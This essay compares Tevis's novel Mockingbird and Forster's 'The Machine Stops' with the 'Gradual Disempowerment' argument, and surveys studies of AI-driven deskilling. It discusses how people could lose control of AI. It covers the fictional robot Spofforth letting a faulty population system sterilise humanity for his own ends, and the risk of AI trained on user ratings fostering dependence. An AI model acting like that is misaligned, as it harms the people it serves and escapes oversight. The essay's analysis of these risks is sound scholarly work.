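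Other critics thought the novel less original than its admirers did. Michael Bishop, in the *Washington Post* in March 1980, found it engrossing but said that Doubleday's comparisons with *Brave New World* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* made it sound more original than it was. The publisher's page quotes the *Post* on the book's "undeniable narrative power" but omits his reservation. Bill Carlin, in the magazine *Vector*, also found the plot derivative but thought Tevis's sincerity and simple prose made up for this. Bruce Gillespie was much harsher in *SF Commentary* in 1981, calling the novel "remarkably bad" and objecting to its simple treatment of a future without literacy. Fantasy Literature's reviewer enjoyed the book but also found it hard to believe that American society would choose to be illiterate.

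Sallis quotes a more generous explanation from the novelist Jonathan Lethem, who thought Tevis wrote science fiction with "a sort of beautiful literary amnesia", as if nobody had written it before. That may be why the borrowed parts bother some readers and not others. Bishop's judgement seems fair, since the drug, the lost books and the taboo on touching were all in print by 1953, and Spofforth is the main thing Tevis added.

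### Forster as a warning about AI

Several recent writers have read Forster's "The Machine Stops" as a warning about AI, but none of them mentions *Mockingbird*. MIT Technology Review's earlier *Fiction That Gets AI Right* (2017) includes Forster's story in its short list of works that are perceptive about how advanced AI will affect people, but it doesn't include anything by Tevis.

The law professor Daniel Solove, in *A Century Ago, E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" Predicted How AI...*, is mainly concerned with second-hand knowledge. He picks out the lecturer who tells an audience to prefer ideas that are "if possible tenth-hand", and compares this with AI summaries in search engines, which people read instead of the original pages, so the people who wrote those pages lose readers. The comparison fits because Forster's lecturers also depend on other people's lectures. Solove also complains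 that people accept AI writing that is merely "good enough" and often hollow. This complaint may not last as well, because better AI writing would remove it and could leave people more dependent.

The Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops*, by its founder, connects Forster's story with Alexis de Tocqueville's fear of a government that keeps people safe and comfortable while taking away their independence. It warns of two present dangers, recommendation systems, which it estimates already shape about a fifth of people's waking lives, and top-down proposals for governing AI. Forster's story gives some support to the worry about top-down control, since its Committee threatens Kuno with death and decides who may have children. But the Committee didn't create people's dependence on the Machine, and people still wouldn't have known how to repair the beds if the Committee had been weaker.

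The UnHerd essay suggests that AI may already resemble Forster's Machine because nobody understands it well enough to repair it. But the Machine's builders once understood it and their successors lost that knowledge, whereas the developers of today's AI models have never been able to explain fully how the models work.

*Before the Machine Stops*, by Xing, offers the reading closest to current work on AI safety. Xing notes that the Machine doesn't deceive anyone or resist being switched off. Researchers usually ask whether an AI system will let people correct it, but Xing thinks Forster's story raises a different question: "will we retain the capacity to correct the AI?" The Machine shapes what people want, and they judge it by those wants, so their approval no longer shows whether it is serving them well. Xing concludes that a system that becomes indispensable before it becomes trustworthy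 has already escaped human control.

Xing overstates how content Forster's people are, writing that almost no one in the story is unhappy. Vashti is irritable from the first page, and people complain bitterly about each new fault. They stop minding only after the committees have received their complaints and nothing has improved. For some time after they lose the means to fix what is wrong, they can still tell that something is wrong.

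## Where the novel matches the argument and where it does not

Forster's characters complain when the Machine fails, but most people in *Mockingbird* haven't noticed that there have been no births for thirty years. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the novel with "Gradual Disempowerment". The two are closely matched on how people might lose control. They differ more on what the machines would be like afterwards, and so on whether people could recover.

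### Handing over control

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI system setting out to take it. Tevis tells much the same story. His future has had wars over energy, but not against robots. Solange, the first Make Nine, came after those wars. Its makers designed it to give people what they wanted, and it invented a safe and practically unlimited nuclear battery. Later, Solange and Spofforth decided between themselves to end private car production. Spofforth mentions this to Mary Lou in passing, and nobody seems to have objected.

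By Bentley's time, people follow the rules of a government that may no longer exist. While Bentley is working on a thought bus in New York, a man warns him that it is illegal to tamper with government property. When Bentley asks which government, the man has no answer and repeats the warning.

Most of the robots do roughly what their makers wanted, but people have still lost control. This fits another claim in the paper, that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent disempowerment.

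### Losing the ability to check

Bentley stays with a Christian community in a shopping mall, where the label on a jar of sopors describes them as fertility inhibitors. The community's members take the pills, but none of them can read the label, and they speak of their lack of children as a plague.

The mall's garage is full of thought buses that the community believes are useless. Bentley looks them up in a robot repair manual and works on them with a hammer and chisel. He wrecks two buses and gets the third one running.

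People might also be unable to check the machines because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, AI would work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for anyone to supervise closely. Reading a manual wouldn't solve that. Tevis's machines are simple enough for one stubborn amateur to repair, so education is a much better remedy in his world than it might be in ours.

### Comfort

Kulveit and colleagues think growing wealth could hide people's loss of influence, but nobody in *Mockingbird* is getting richer. People eat soya bars and algae burgers, and the lift in the Empire State Building is out of order. Pills and television, rather than wealth, keep them quiet.

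While Bentley shouts at a robot in a Burger Chef restaurant, the other customers sit in their booths with their eyes closed. Some of the booths are blackened where people have set themselves on fire. Even knowing the truth may not change anyone's mind. Bentley tells Annabel, a woman in the Christian community who had always wanted children, that the pills cause infertility. She answers that it is too late for her, and that she couldn't bear to live there without them.

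The novel only partly matches relative disempowerment, in which people would really be well off. The comfort in the novel hides people's loss of power much better than it hides their unhappiness.

### The toaster factory

Bentley is walking north along the coast in winter, ill and very hungry, when he comes to a large building with lit windows. Inside, machines along three conveyor belts turn sheet steel into toasters while Make Two robots watch. At the end of the line, a Make Three inspector switches on each toaster, sees that it doesn't heat up and throws it into a bin. When the bin is full, another robot feeds the toasters into a machine that turns them back into sheet steel. Nothing enters or leaves the factory, and Bentley thinks it could have been running like this for centuries.

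He stays for five days, living on the robots' rations. Before he leaves, he finds that a small chip has stuck sideways in a hopper, so none of the toasters is getting the part. He shakes it loose and the next toaster works. The inspector shows no surprise and starts packing toasters into a box.

Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that grows quickly while almost all of its activity serves "human-irrelevant goals", such as building computers to run calculations that no person understands. Bentley's factory is the novel's closest equivalent, since it keeps producing without serving anybody. But it does very little harm because it reuses its own steel and never expands, whereas AI businesses might outbid people for land and energy. The factory is also still meant to make toasters for people, so freeing one chip makes it useful again. An economy that had found customers other than people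 wouldn't be malfunctioning, so no similar repair would make it serve people again.

### Why there are no children

The population in *Mockingbird* was already shrinking for human reasons, including a loss of interest in having children. But births stopped completely for a mechanical reason, which Spofforth explains to Mary Lou.

An automatic system tracks the population and controls what goes into the sopors, adding a contraceptive when there are too many pregnancies and leaving it out when there are too few. Around the time Mary Lou was born, a resistor failed, and the system began receiving a false signal that the population was too high. It has been working to reduce the population ever since, even though most of her generation became sterile at school.

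Spofforth used to run Population Control and understands the equipment. Mary Lou asks whether he could have replaced the resistor. He says he doesn't know, because he never tried.

Spofforth has a reason not to try to fix the machine that is ending the human race. He wants to die, but his makers' rule prevents him from killing himself while there are people left to serve, presumably because they wanted a servant that would last. The rule stops him from jumping off a building but doesn't require him to fix the machine. When Mary Lou becomes pregnant, he asks her to have an abortion, because the child might keep him alive for another seventy years.

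This is a good example of what AI researchers call a misspecified goal, an instruction that leaves out something the people who wrote it took for granted. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence because companies and governments no longer need them, which can happen without a mistake of this kind or a machine with a motive like Spofforth's. Better instructions might have saved the people in the novel, but changing one machine's instructions would not make employers need workers again.

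Still, gradual disempowerment explains how Spofforth was able to let humanity die out, though not why he chose to. He had the opportunity only because people had already given up the work of counting births, distributing medicine and repairing equipment. He rose through a series of jobs that people no longer did, without seizing power. The resistor failed by accident, but in a society that still kept its own records, someone would have noticed within a year or two.

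### Machines that get worse

The blog Classics of Science Fiction calls Tevis's robots a declining species that looks after people very poorly. Real AI, by contrast, is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting.

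Because working robots are scarce in Tevis's world, people still have jobs. Old men sweep floors when the Make Fours break down, and prisoners make shoes. When Bentley asks for a robot to help splice his fragile films, Spofforth says it would be too expensive. These jobs should give people some of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues think AI will take away. They could strike, though it never seems to occur to them. Workers competing with AI that is cheap to copy and keeps improving would have much less to bargain with.

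Tevis's robots did improve once. Spofforth keeps a row of models in his office, starting with a four-armed machine on wheels and ending with a small figure of himself. Progress seems to have stopped when the Make Nines began to kill themselves and factories went back to making simpler robots. So the paper may describe an earlier stage of the same history, when the machines were still getting better. But Kulveit and colleagues give no reason to expect AI to decline later, so people might wait for a breakdown that never comes.

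### Competition and laws

Much of the paper's argument depends on competition between companies and between countries, but neither is obvious in Tevis's society. Spofforth trained to run a car monopoly, and he tells Mary Lou that he could stop the contraceptives worldwide.

Competition does appear in the history Spofforth gives her, however. He says that car and oil companies bribed city officials to tear up tram tracks, and advertised in newspapers to win over the public, so that they could sell more cars and petrol. In his view, dependence on cars prepared people to depend on television, then robots and finally drugs. This is very close to the paper's point about companies using wealth to gain political influence. But it is one speech about the distant past, and none of the characters has to compete with anybody.

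Laws also play the role in *Mockingbird* that incentives play in "Gradual Disempowerment". Bentley goes to prison partly for reading, while in the paper's scenario nobody would need to ban it. But the ban did little to end reading, which had died out long before. Spofforth also gives drugs much of the blame for the end of conversation, and says the privacy rules reinforced the change. Another Make Nine robot invented those rules because it believed people really wanted them once they had drugs to occupy them. In that respect, the rules are more like a service than a conventional tyranny.

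The difference still matters for anyone trying to resist, because Bentley can disobey a ban on reading, but a translator whose clients have all switched to AI has no such rule to disobey.

### Whether people could recover

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose control. In *Mockingbird*, two people who can read begin to regain it, largely because robots still obey anyone who speaks to them firmly. When Bentley tries to take food without a credit card, a robot guard begins to arrest him but leaves when he shouts at it. Mary Lou gets rid of a guard at the zoo in the same way. Most people have never tried this. In the paper's scenario, people might still give orders, but companies and governments that no longer needed people would have little reason to obey.

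Yet Tevis's characters nearly lose everything for good. Mary Lou has never seen anyone younger than herself. She thinks that other women could have children if they stopped taking the pills, but a few decades later there would have been nobody left to try. Her own chance depends on having run away from school before the sterilisation was complete, and on Spofforth's wish to die. He tells her that he could stop all the sopors, and she offers to push him off the Empire State Building once her baby is born. Without this luck, their society would have died out, which Kulveit and colleagues also consider a possible result of gradual disempowerment.

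### Do people lose skills to machines?

The novel and the paper share the premise that people come to depend on whatever replaces their own effort. Researchers can test this premise, and the evidence so far gives it some support.

Americans read less than they used to. Bone and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of people in the American Time Use Survey who had read for pleasure on the day surveyed fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so chatbots can't be responsible for most of the decline. The survey measures how often people read, not how well, so the decline is evidence of a weakening habit but doesn't show that Americans are becoming illiterate.

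The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skills comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews. Experienced doctors at several centres began using AI to help them find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When they worked without it afterwards, the share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly. *Brainrot* (2026), an overview of AI and deskilling, says that the colonoscopies were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. But the fall comes from comparing procedures before and after AI was introduced, and patients weren't randomly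 assigned to those two periods.

Studies of learners are closer to *Mockingbird* than studies of doctors, because Bentley's generation was never taught to read and so had no skill to lose. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with a simulated AI assistant available for part of the time. They used it more when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Since people chose whether to ask, some of those who did may have been weaker to begin with. How much thinking people still did for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they asked. The experiment was short and covered only one kind of puzzle.

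*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) suggests that this kind of harm is avoidable. Some participants received feedback that encouraged them to notice how much of their thinking they were handing to the AI. On a later test without AI, they did about as well as people who had never had the AI. The feedback prevented a loss in this experiment but didn't clearly improve performance beyond that.

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss matters when people need the skill to understand their situation, judge it by their own values or act on those values. By this test, the people in *Mockingbird* can manage without toasters, since they toast bread on a fork over a flame, but they need reading, because through it they would have learned why they had no children.

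The same study looked for signs of this more serious loss in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, counted conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Problems were more frequent when people asked about relationships or health. Some users had the AI write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

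Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users chose to rate. The researchers don't know why, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. They could usually tell that a conversation might do harm, but not whether it did. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train AI on such ratings, they may teach it to encourage dependence that people enjoy at the time, much as Tevis's characters enjoy their sopors.
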